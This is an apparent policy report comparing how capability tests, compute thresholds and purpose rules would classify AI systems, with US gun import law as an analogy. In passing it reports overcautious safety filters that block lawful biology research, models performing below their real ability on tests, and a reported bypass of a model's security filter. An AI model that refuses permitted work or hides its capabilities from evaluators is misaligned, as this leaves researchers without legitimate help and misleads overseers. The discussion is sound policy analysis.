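Tests measure ability more directly, but they stop distinguishing between models as scores near the maximum. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020. GPT-3, the best model at the time, scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 per cent in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent. A 2020 statute that classified models by their MMLU scores would now treat nearly every leading model alike.

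Even a fresh test gives different results depending on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gave separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, because a single forecast would have hidden how much depended on that effort.

In November 2026 results that Mowshowitz quoted in a post, ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. A law with a threshold of 75 per cent on the standard setup would have covered Fable but not Astra, even though Astra solved the whole test on the adapted setup.

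For a rule about latent capability, the 100 per cent score from the adapted test is the better evidence, because it shows that the model already had the ability and that the standard setup had failed to bring it out. But only the standard setup treats every developer alike. Adapting a test takes time and knowledge of the particular model, which the developer has and a regulator usually lacks. The developer also has no incentive to help if a higher score brings more duties.

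A low score may only show that the testers didn't try hard enough, so a high score deserves more weight. Models may also perform below their real ability in tests. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains why upper bounds on ability matter for the safety policies of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which justify releases partly by showing that a model falls short of some dangerous level. If a model passes every available test, its developer can't use those tests to show this.

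METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less, too short to find the limit of a model that can do longer ones. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure for METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes tasks estimated to take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. Each extension makes testing more expensive, because somebody has to write longer tasks and estimate how long a person would need for them.

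Work with no checkable answer is even harder to grade. In one of the new tasks, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. That result is informative about the models, but a developer contesting a legal classification could reasonably ask whether different judges would have agreed.

### Testing for biology and hacking

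Tests for one dangerous ability avoid some of these problems because they measure something narrower. In biology, the cheapest method is to ask a model written questions about laboratory work. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a more realistic method, in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate.

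Such a study comes close to showing whether the model makes an attack more likely to succeed, which is what a legislator wants to know. However, it needs many people. If 5 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 9 of 20 succeed with it, the difference is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about minus 9 to plus 49. Testers would need about 85 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The developer might replace the model before the testers had recruited and trained that many people.

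Hacking tests are faster. In a typical exercise, a model must find a planted flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so a computer can mark the result. Cybench, one of the tests in Apollo Research's forecasts, consists of exercises like these. Harder tests put the model in a simulated company network where it must carry out many steps in order. Success in an exercise doesn't prove that a real attack would work, because a planted flaw on a quiet network is easier to exploit than a real target with defenders watching. But Claude and its rivals have shown that the ability to find flaws transfers to real software.

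The dispute over Fable 5 showed that a hacking test also needs a comparison with other models. If a model's weakest competitors can do the same task, its success is no reason to regulate it more strictly than them. Officials would therefore have to run the same test, with similar effort, on every leading model and on new ones as they appeared.

### Abilities that a model gains later

A developer or customer can make an AI model more capable after a regulator has classified it, and most measures don't register the change.

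| Later change | Training compute | Pretraining loss | New test of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code | No change | No change | Shows the gain if testers use the same tools |
| Fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples | Rises slightly | Original figure no longer describes the model | Shows the gain |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Small total for the new model | Describes only the new model | Shows the ability if somebody tests the smaller model |
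| Longer reasoning before each answer | No change | No change | Shows the gain if testers allow as much reasoning |

Longer reasoning is the least visible of these changes. A developer can let a model work on a problem for thirty times as long by changing a setting, and the extra computing happens when somebody uses the model, so it doesn't count toward any training threshold. The same model may therefore pass a test only for customers who pay for more reasoning. A test for legal purposes should use the longest reasoning setting the developer sells, or a higher one if the developer has published the model's parameters, because then anyone can choose the setting.

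To classify a changed product, officials must also decide whether the model or the system changed. Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system adds the other components, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. By this definition, fine-tuning changes the model, while adding a web browser changes only the system. The distinction helps officials decide which firm should report, but it doesn't show which change is more dangerous, since letting a model run code may increase the danger much more than a little extra training.

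Retesting after every change would be impractical. Regulators could require a new test only after specified events, such as a new kind of tool, a large increase in reasoning or a certain amount of further training. That would work for a developer that controls its own model, but it would do little about fine-tuning by others once the parameters are public. Testers would therefore have to try fine-tuning the model before its release.

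### What a court would need

A developer may challenge its classification in court, where a capability measurement counts for little unless the other side can examine how it was produced. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal trial judges to consider, among other things, whether a scientific method has been tested, what its error rate is and whether standards control its use. Courts review agency decisions more leniently, as gun importers discovered, but these are sensible questions for any measure that decides legal status.

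Two auditors with the same records should count nearly the same compute. Loss is also repeatable if both have the base model and the same text. Tests of general models are less repeatable. Wang and colleagues point out that a system built for one task has an obvious test target and a limited range of inputs, and different evaluators can reproduce the result. General models have no such target, and their results vary with prompting and fine-tuning.

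If a regulation specified every prompt and tool, the result would be repeatable but the test would miss some abilities, as the standard ARC setup did. A better rule would specify the minimum effort, such as the testers' hours, budget and tools, and count the highest score anybody achieves without leaking the answers or otherwise cheating. Later testers could raise the score, but they would have to publish their setup or show it to the developer so that others could reproduce the run.

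The hacking benchmark that the White House ordered in June is classified, so developers can't examine it and point out any flaws. To let developers challenge such a test, officials could publish its method and sample questions, keep the real questions secret, and let an independent expert inspect them on the developer's behalf.

Companies can also keep evidence secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave evaluators unusual access but kept the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the support for them, but readers couldn't check the reasoning. A judge could see such material in private, but competitors and the public, who are the most likely to challenge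 a decision that a model is safe, could not.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on its capability index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law regulated models scoring above 155, the best estimate would leave Gemini 3 Pro unregulated, but its true score could be above the threshold. A legislature should decide in advance how to treat such cases. It could regulate a model when the top of its interval is above the threshold, which is cautious, or only when the bottom is, which favours the developer.

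A threshold can include a number and still be vague, as Anthropic's safety policy shows. The policy applies extra measures when AI has doubled the speed of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In November 2026 the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's public report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had apparently already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that assessment or see the redacted evidence. Such a disagreement does little harm under a voluntary policy, but under a statute it could decide whether a company was breaking the law.

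### When a rough measure is enough

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that this precision is unnecessary if crossing the line only brings closer review. The developer of a harmless model that exceeds the threshold loses some time on forms and tests before the review shows that the model is harmless. Europe's presumption works partly in this way. Wang and colleagues would accept a technical proxy as a last resort, where rules on uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm.

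The reply answers the complaint that compute thresholds cover too many models. It doesn't address the problem raised by Anthropic's disclosure, which is that a threshold can leave models out, because nobody reviews a model that falls below it. A rough measure can therefore serve as a first filter only if legislators set the threshold low and let officials add models that it misses. Europe's law gives officials that power, but California's doesn't.

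Kaplan recommends keeping loss as an early warning and adding tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. Independent evaluators working inside the company would check the results. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting such evaluators.

Their access matters because the strongest models may not be on sale. In November, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A regulator that starts measuring at release would have missed the stronger model, which the company was already using internally.

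## Which kind of rule discourages more lawful work?

Testing models before release can help a regulator catch dangerous ones earlier, but it can also delay harmless ones. Classification rules burden lawful activity in three ways. Legislators may leave a legitimate use out of the definition. A firm may hold back a product that the law allows because it can't be sure officials will agree. Officials may reclassify a product after a firm has invested in it. Reclassification is the best documented of the three, since a firm that loses money complains or sues, while firms don't have to report products they decide not to launch.

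### What "sporting" leaves out

Someone who wants a foreign pistol for home protection has a lawful reason to own it, but ATF considers only hunting and organised target shooting when it applies the import test. Funk (1995), in *Gun Control and Economic Discrimination*, objects to sorting handguns by sporting use because many people buy them for self-defence. Funk also notes that the Gun Control Act names "personal protection" among the lawful activities that Congress did not want to burden unduly.

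That wording comes from the Act's opening declaration, and Congress did not repeat it in the import section. A general declaration doesn't override a specific condition, so ATF is probably right about what the statute requires. The policy objection is stronger, because Congress accepted self-defence as a legitimate reason to own a gun but gave importers no way to qualify a gun by showing that it suits that purpose.

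The loss to buyers is harder to estimate. Funk puts defensive gun uses at between one million and 2.5 million a year, while the federal survey of crime victims has produced figures in the tens of thousands. Neither number measures the loss, because a homeowner can still buy an American gun or one of the many foreign pistols that pass ATF's points sheet. The sheet mainly keeps out pistols that are small, light or cheaply made.

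The loss therefore falls mostly on people with little money. Funk makes this argument against state "melting-point" laws, which ban handguns made of metal that melts or deforms at fairly low temperatures. In South Carolina, those laws and ATF's rules together removed about a tenth of the handguns on the retail market, and Funk says the melting-point laws removed the most affordable ones. ATF's sheet has a similar bias, since it gives points for a forged steel frame whether or not the buyer cares about target shooting.

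Collectors have done better. Since 1984, licensed importers have been able to bring in rifles and shotguns that ATF lists as curios or relics, even if the guns fail the sporting-purposes test. Guns usually make the list because they are at least fifty years old. Listed handguns must still pass the test. People who shoot at cans lose the least, because they can use almost any gun.

### Did import limits serve American gunmakers?

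Newhard (2015), in *'Bootleggers' and Gun Control*, argues that the import rules protected domestic manufacturers. The title refers to economist Bruce Yandle's theory that moral campaigners and businesses with money at stake often support the same regulation for different reasons. When Senator John Kennedy proposed a bill in 1958 to limit surplus imports, he singled out five Massachusetts gunmakers that would benefit. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the bill and suggested that gunmakers take their complaint to the Tariff Commission. By 1963, according to a newspaper report that Newhard cites, seven large manufacturers had helped Senator Dodd's subcommittee draft its bill.

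American firms gained from the 1989 rifle ban. A lawyer for the German maker Heckler & Koch said it had lost 20 per cent of its business, while smaller American factories sold semiautomatic rifles as fast as they could make them. Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady conceded to a House subcommittee that 17 domestic makes had the same characteristics as the barred imports. Some of the extra demand came from buyers who feared that the government would ban domestic rifles next, so the import rule did not cause all of it.

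This evidence shows who benefited and that some manufacturers wanted import limits, but not that protecting them was Congress's main reason for acting in 1968. Senators had rejected John Kennedy's openly protectionist bill ten years earlier, and they passed import controls only after crime had risen sharply and assassins had killed Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. Concern about crime was probably why the controls passed, and the interests of domestic manufacturers help to explain why the test applied only to imported guns.

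Defenders of the test reply that it deprived Americans of very little, because similar domestic guns stayed on sale. This is a good answer for most buyers, but it weakens the safety argument, since a criminal could buy the American gun too. It also does not address the harm to importers. Large foreign companies such as Beretta, Glock and Heckler & Koch could open American factories, as Newhard describes, but a dealer like Gun South, whose shipment Customs had seized, could not.

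### How much has Europe's purpose rule discouraged?

The EU's AI Act applies its high-risk duties only to listed uses, so legislators are unlikely to burden a legitimate use by overlooking it. The Act instead discourages lawful work when firms can't tell whether a listed use covers them.

The best-known cases of companies withholding AI from Europeans have little to do with these categories. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming Llama models that handle both images and text in the EU, and blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its dispute was mainly about data protection, since Irish officials had asked it to stop training on Europeans' public posts. Apple held back AI features for the iPhone that summer, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and brought them to European iPhones in spring 2025. Both companies' statements are good evidence of the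 delays, because the companies offered the products elsewhere, but weaker evidence of the cause, because both were arguing with those regulators at the time.

Few withdrawals are likely under the high-risk rules before they take effect, so the evidence for now is mostly surveys. In late 2022 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, questioned 113 European AI start-ups about the draft Act. Sixteen per cent, or about 18 firms, were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. Firms can consider such steps without committing to them, and legislators later softened the draft, so the survey is better evidence of how worried firms were than of what they would do.

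Another appliedAI study, from 2023, is more useful because it classified actual systems. Of 106 business uses of AI, it classified 18 per cent as high-risk, 42 per cent as not high-risk and 40 per cent as unclear. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. A firm in the unclear group has to pay for compliance it may not need, drop the product or risk breaking the law. The exemption in Article 6(3) and the Commission's draft examples should shrink that group, though they also raise new questions.

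Companies have also narrowed their terms of use. Since October 2025, OpenAI has barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in fields such as employment, education, credit and migration, which overlap heavily with those listed in Annex III. OpenAI applies the policy worldwide and has other reasons to avoid such uses, including lawsuits and bad publicity, so it is unknown how much the Act contributed to the change.

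Contract terms that forbid a use mostly deter careful customers. A hospital or school with a legal department will not buy a product for a forbidden use, even if the product would do the job safely. A small employer who never reads the contract carries on as before. Because the developer loses only the sales to customers who respect its terms, a purpose rule that can be escaped by editing a document is easy for firms to avoid and discourages fairly little lawful work.

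### Open models and blocked researchers

A rule based on what a product does is harder to avoid with a disclaimer, so a firm may keep the product off the market instead. Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law, for example, requires companies to get written consent before they collect scans of people's faces, and lets individuals sue for damages. It applies to a toy that greets its owner as well as to a camera that tracks shoppers. Sony's robot dog Aibo uses face recognition to tell family members apart. Sony sells it in other American states but not in Illinois, and has cited the state's regulation as the reason.

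Capability rules for AI put a similar burden on open-weight developers, who publish a model's parameters for anyone to run and modify. A purpose rule barely affects them, since they can publish a model without offering it for any particular use. The EU Act also exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of the documentation duties for general-purpose models, unless the model has systemic risk. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and add filters. An open-weight developer can do neither once people have downloaded the parameters, so a duty that a closed developer can meet with some engineering work may keep an open-weight developer from releasing the model.

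Drafters can avoid discouraging lawful work on open-weight models. When open-weight developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers, California's legislators limited the shutdown duty in SB 1047 to copies under the developer's control. A federal rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded that May, restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted published weights. Both provisions protected lawful work but gave up control over the models that are hardest to recall.

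Careful testing may be less of a burden than an exemption. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss to run more safety tests. Its researchers trained a version on biology and hacking to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. They concluded that it stayed below the company's own danger threshold, and OpenAI released the model in August, after a delay of a few weeks. The same tests would be a heavier burden for a university laboratory or a small company, which has fewer staff and less computing power.

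Biologists and security researchers face a different obstacle, the filters that developers fit to their strongest models to refuse dangerous requests. These can block lawful work because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question. In January 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that an experimental filter against misuse in areas such as chemical weapons raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. But if all the extra refusals fell on the one conversation in a hundred that concerned advanced biology or chemistry, the filter would block 38 per cent of those conversations. It is unclear how concentrated the refusals are, and companies rarely publish refusal rates for particular professions.

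Some developers remove a dangerous ability from the model itself. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA that they published in 2025. This makes the model less useful to attackers, but also to scientists who study crop diseases. A skilled team can restore some of the ability with further training, which reduces both the loss to research and the protection against misuse.

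These precautions are company policies, not legal duties. They still show what a capability law would require, because a legislature that ordered developers to block dangerous biology would have the same difficulty telling researchers from attackers. The usual remedy is to vet users and give approved ones fuller access, which favours large institutions with compliance offices over independent security researchers, who find many software flaws.

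Reclassification can cause losses under either kind of rule. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models without warning in June 2026, though only for a few weeks, and Colorado firms lost whatever they had spent preparing for the state's 2024 law. A rule that made developers destroy a model would cause far greater losses.

### A ban on "precursors"

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes that far. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Its definitions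 still matter because later bills may borrow them.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance in a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The usual definition is much stricter. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes superintelligence as better than the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields. A chatbot that translates, writes, programs and does mathematics as well as an ordinary adult falls far short of that standard, but it may already meet the sponsors' definition.

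*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique in the libertarian magazine Reason, focuses on another part of the bill. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Another concerns hacking. The table compares these definitions with systems that already exist.

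| Definition | Existing systems that may qualify | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Agents that write and test AI code, and perhaps older software that chooses a model's settings | Whether automating part of the process is enough |
| Greatly accelerating AI research | Anthropic's recent Claude models | How much faster counts as "greatly" |
| Hacking into computers | The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face | Whether officials test a model with or without its safeguards |
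| Matching human performance in a broad range of tasks | Most leading general-purpose models | Which humans, and how many tasks |

The sponsors supported the critics' case when they announced the bill, saying that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. Scientific American also reports that leading models write and refine their own software. But a court would interpret the text of the law, and it could read "the process" to mean AI research as a whole. Models that still need people to direct them might then not count as able to "automate" it.

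They would have more trouble with "greatly accelerate". Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had recently improved at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Without AI, then, the rate would have been less than 1.5 times the earlier one, so by this estimate AI made progress at least a third faster. A prosecutor and a developer would disagree about whether a third is "great", and a prison sentence would depend on the answer.

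Two other drafting choices widen the ban's effect on lawful work. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so someone who makes an honest mistake about an unclear definition might still be liable. The ban also covers possession, so it could apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model as well as to the company that trained it. Security researchers often study a model's hacking ability to defend against it, and under the wording Reason describes, they could commit an offence by having the model.

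Opposition also comes from people who favour regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the proposal "clearly goes too far", objecting to a permanent ban that the United States would impose alone. He was responding to the sponsors' announcement, three weeks before they introduced the bill, so his objection concerns the ban itself more than the list of precursors.

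### What a milder rule might miss

The sponsors accept a large loss of lawful work because they fear something much worse. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control. Some people who build AI agree. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, who thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the current course. A researcher on OpenAI's safety staff also endorsed the bill.

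The two sides can't settle this by counting cancelled products, because the answer also depends on how much a rule lowers the chance of disaster. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year in lawful work and might prevent a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by one in a thousand. Someone who thinks it would lower the chance by one in ten should accept a far costlier rule, while someone who thinks the reduction is one in a hundred thousand should reject this one. The possible loss would be larger still if the catastrophe were permanent.

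But a strict rule still needs a careful definition, even when a high estimate of the danger justifies the rule. If the bill covered old software for choosing a model's settings, it would add to the burden without making anybody safer. The sponsors' best answer is that a narrow definition encourages developers to stay just outside it, as rifle makers did after 1989, and that a ban limited to finished superintelligence would come too late. This is a good reason to regulate some abilities before they become dangerous, but it supports testing and supervision at that stage more clearly than prison for possession.

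Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thinks Republicans might support it. The narrower bill would drop the hacking trait and the comparison with human performance, but it would still have to define recursive self-improvement, which is the hardest term to define. Reason points out that the present bill mentions the term once and never defines it. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also treats automated AI research as an urgent danger, but it proposes that Congress begin with a special committee. That would discourage almost no lawful work, and the laboratories could continue their work while the committee met.

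People who prefer to regulate uses worry about different victims, such as qualified job applicants rejected by a small program. The program needs little computing power and has none of the dangerous abilities that hacking or biology tests are meant to detect. A capability rule could stop all work on advanced models and still leave those applicants with no explanation and no remedy.

The gun debate divides in a similar way. Senator Joe Biden asked in 1989 why, if it made sense to ban imported assault weapons, the government should not ban similar weapons made at home. He thought the import test was too weak because it left equally dangerous American-made guns on sale. Funk worried about people who need a cheap gun for protection and can't get one. Widening the test to domestic guns would answer Biden's objection but make Funk's much more serious, since buyers would no longer have an American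 substitute.

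## How would the same AI systems be sorted under each rule, and at what cost?

The quickest way to compare the four classification triggers is to apply them to the same products:

- a small program that ranks job applicants' CVs;
- the imaginary general chatbot, whose terms of service now forbid medical use;
- a small model for designing proteins, which a university laboratory trained with 2 × 10^23 operations and published for anyone to download;
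- Anthropic's newest frontier model, which the company sells in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

The last of these is real. Like the two models that Commerce restricted in June, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version.

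Suppose a legislature worries about unfair hiring, bad medical advice, computer attacks and biological weapons. Its declared-purpose rule covers a system if the maker's documents offer it for hiring or medical care. The rule doesn't list attacks because no seller advertises a system for them. An objective-intent rule covers a system if evidence shows the maker supplies it for hiring, medical care, computer attacks or biological weapons. The feature test covers a system that scores people, runs code without a person's approval, or was trained on the genetic sequences of viruses that infect humans. The capability rule covers a system if testers can get serious help from it with a network attack or a dangerous pathogen.

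| System | Declared purpose | Objective intent | Feature test | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Chatbot that excludes medical use | Not covered | Depends on its marketing and design | Covered once it can run code | Depends on the model behind it |
| Protein-design model | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered only if it learned from the listed viruses | Unknown without laboratory work |
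| Fable 5.2 | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered | Depends on whether testers switch off the safeguards |
| Mythos 5.2 | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably covered |

### Where the rules disagree

The capability rule leaves out the CV tool because a program that ranks applicants can't break into a network. Adding "can rank people" to the list of dangerous abilities would cover nearly every chatbot. The other rules cover the tool easily, and the provider's brochure is usually enough to prove it.

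Related products are harder to classify. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German start-ups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, gives the example of shift-planning software. It might be low-risk if it works from the expected number of customers, but could easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. An official would have to see the program's inputs to classify it, and a brochure may not list them.

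The chatbot's exclusion works under the declared-purpose rule, but only for medicine. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider that markets broadly would also have to rule out recruitment and every other listed use it wants to avoid. An official who disputes an exclusion has to find examples or advertising that contradict it.

Lawyers had disagreed about this before the draft appeared. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* quotes Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance, who thought a provider could argue that failing to prevent a use is different from intending it. According to the article, regulators would likely reply that a provider that lists hiring as an acceptable use has admitted to intending it.

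CEE Legal Matters also describes how one employee's misuse might turn an employer into a provider. If Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant and an employee does so anyway, a rejected applicant could find out by asking the employer for the personal data it holds. The employer could then be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

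Most of the rules do not cover the protein model. A laboratory that designs medicines has an innocent purpose and evidence of it. The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and its compute presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The protein model's training compute would also be one-fiftieth of the Act's threshold and one five-hundredth of California's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which this model would have crossed, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

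The protein model's capability is also hard to measure. A computer can score its designs, but someone has to make the proteins to learn whether they work, and making a dangerous one would create the hazard the rule is meant to prevent. Testers would have to use harmless stand-ins and argue that the results carry over. The outcome would depend heavily on who had the burden of proof, because officials could rarely prove danger and a laboratory required to prove safety might never publish.

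General models are also starting to do the work of specialist ones. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target. A rule written only for biological models would miss that ability in a general model.

Fable and Mythos took the same computing power to train and have the same pretraining loss, so a rule based on either measure treats them alike. A test of the finished products would distinguish them. In most of Anthropic's own applications, Fable sends questions flagged by its cybersecurity filter to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. An official who ran a hacking test on Fable as sold would therefore be measuring Opus 4.8 part of the time.

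Anthropic's published results are consistent with this. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 scored almost the same on a test of scientific research tasks, at 74.6 and 75.3 per cent. For the hacking tests, the results include only the Mythos 5.2 scores, such as 76.3 per cent on CyScenarioBench. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model on general sale, scored 67.6 per cent on that test with its safeguards off, higher than the 61.7 per cent scored by Mythos 5.1, the previous restricted model. A law that regulated models scoring above 65 per cent on CyScenarioBench would therefore have covered Opus 5.5 but not Mythos 5.1.

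The burden of proof depends on which version officials classify. If they test the shared model without safeguards, they need only show that it can do something dangerous, but if they test the products separately, Anthropic has to show that Fable's safeguards hold. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the filter added in June to Fable 5, an earlier version, blocked the reported bypass more than 99 per cent of the time. That is strong protection against a single attempt, but if each independent attempt had a one in a hundred chance of succeeding, somebody who tried a hundred times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The figure is therefore useful only with evidence that the company notices and stops repeated attempts.

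Purpose is a poor basis for sorting this pair, because Mythos has the more clearly beneficial purpose but fewer safeguards. For Mythos, it is more useful to know who the customers are and how Anthropic checks them. CEE Legal Matters raises a similar question about a provider that forbids CV screening for everyone except a few valuable clients. One answer is that the provider is offering two systems with different purposes. That makes sense for duties that depend on the customer, but the two systems share a model, which needs only one set of tests and one set of protections against theft.

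### What each rule costs to run

A declared-purpose rule appears to cost officials little because each firm classifies its own products and bears the cost of doing so. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) left the classification of 40 per cent of its 106 business systems unclear. Hiring was an exception, with nine of the ten human-resources systems clearly high-risk.

In the newer German study, appliedAI Institute for Europe examined 628 start-ups and could not classify 69 of them, or 11 per cent. Of the other 559, 142 were high-risk, or 25.4 per cent. The European Commission had predicted in 2021 that 5 to 15 per cent of all AI applications would be high-risk. Depending on how the 69 were classified, the share among all the start-ups could be anywhere from 23 to 34 per cent, a much narrower range than the 18 to 58 per cent of 2023.

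The two studies do not give a direct before-and-after comparison, because the earlier one classified individual systems and the later one classified each start-up by its riskiest product. The later study used a language model and then human reviewers to read descriptions from company websites. Neither study accounted for the exemption in Article 6(3), so both probably overstate the high-risk share. The start-up study also predates the Commission's draft guidelines, whose examples should settle some doubtful cases.

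Firms need help classifying it even when they know their own product. In *Self-Service or Not?*, 67 employees of a very large company classified real systems with an online tool that explained the law. Twenty-one of them reported difficulty with particular questions. Their most common written complaint was about whether one of the 20 product-safety laws that the AI Act refers to required an outside assessment. The researchers deliberately left participants without the company's lawyers, which made their situation closer to a small firm's.

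Classifying a product as high-risk is expensive for the firm that makes it. The German study cites a 2021 estimate for the Commission that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. The median start-up in each of the study's risk groups had raised only €1.4 million to €2.4 million in total, so compliance could take roughly a tenth to a fifth of that. The estimate is old and the typical start-up may have fewer than 50 employees, but even half that cost would matter to such a firm.

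Officials have also struggled to supply the guidance that self-classification needs. The AI Act required the Commission to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026. According to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification Guidelines*, the draft of 19 May was three and a half months late. By early December the final version was ten months late. The draft has 451 numbered paragraphs, whereas ATF's form for imported handguns fits on a page.

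Technical standards took longer still. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, so without the remaining standards, each firm must work out for itself how much testing and documentation is enough.

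An objective-intent rule costs little until officials bring a case. No agency could repeat the Stratus prosecution for thousands of AI products, so most firms would face little risk of prosecution.

The main burden of a feature test is keeping its list of features current. ATF used its 1989 rifle checklist for nine years before adding the magazine criterion, whereas Anthropic released versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable within about five months in 2026.

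Capability rules cover far fewer products than intended-use rules, but each covered product takes much more work. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025 that developers had trained more than 30 models with over 10^25 operations. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. For now, the 10^26 threshold covers developers in very few countries. Schwab and colleagues found that, on published estimates up to the end of July 2026, no developer based in any of their twenty jurisdictions, including the whole EU, had trained a model above it. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada came closest. All these counts rely on outside estimates of compute, which developers seldom confirm.

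Government testers could not keep up with the forecast numbers. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded testing bodies, with about £66 million a year, reported in late 2025 that it had evaluated more than 30 models in two years, or around 15 a year. Kumar and Manning calculate that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would add 14 to 16 models a year, because the threshold rises as training runs grow. A body like the institute could manage that workload, but the threshold would still miss efficient models that need little compute.

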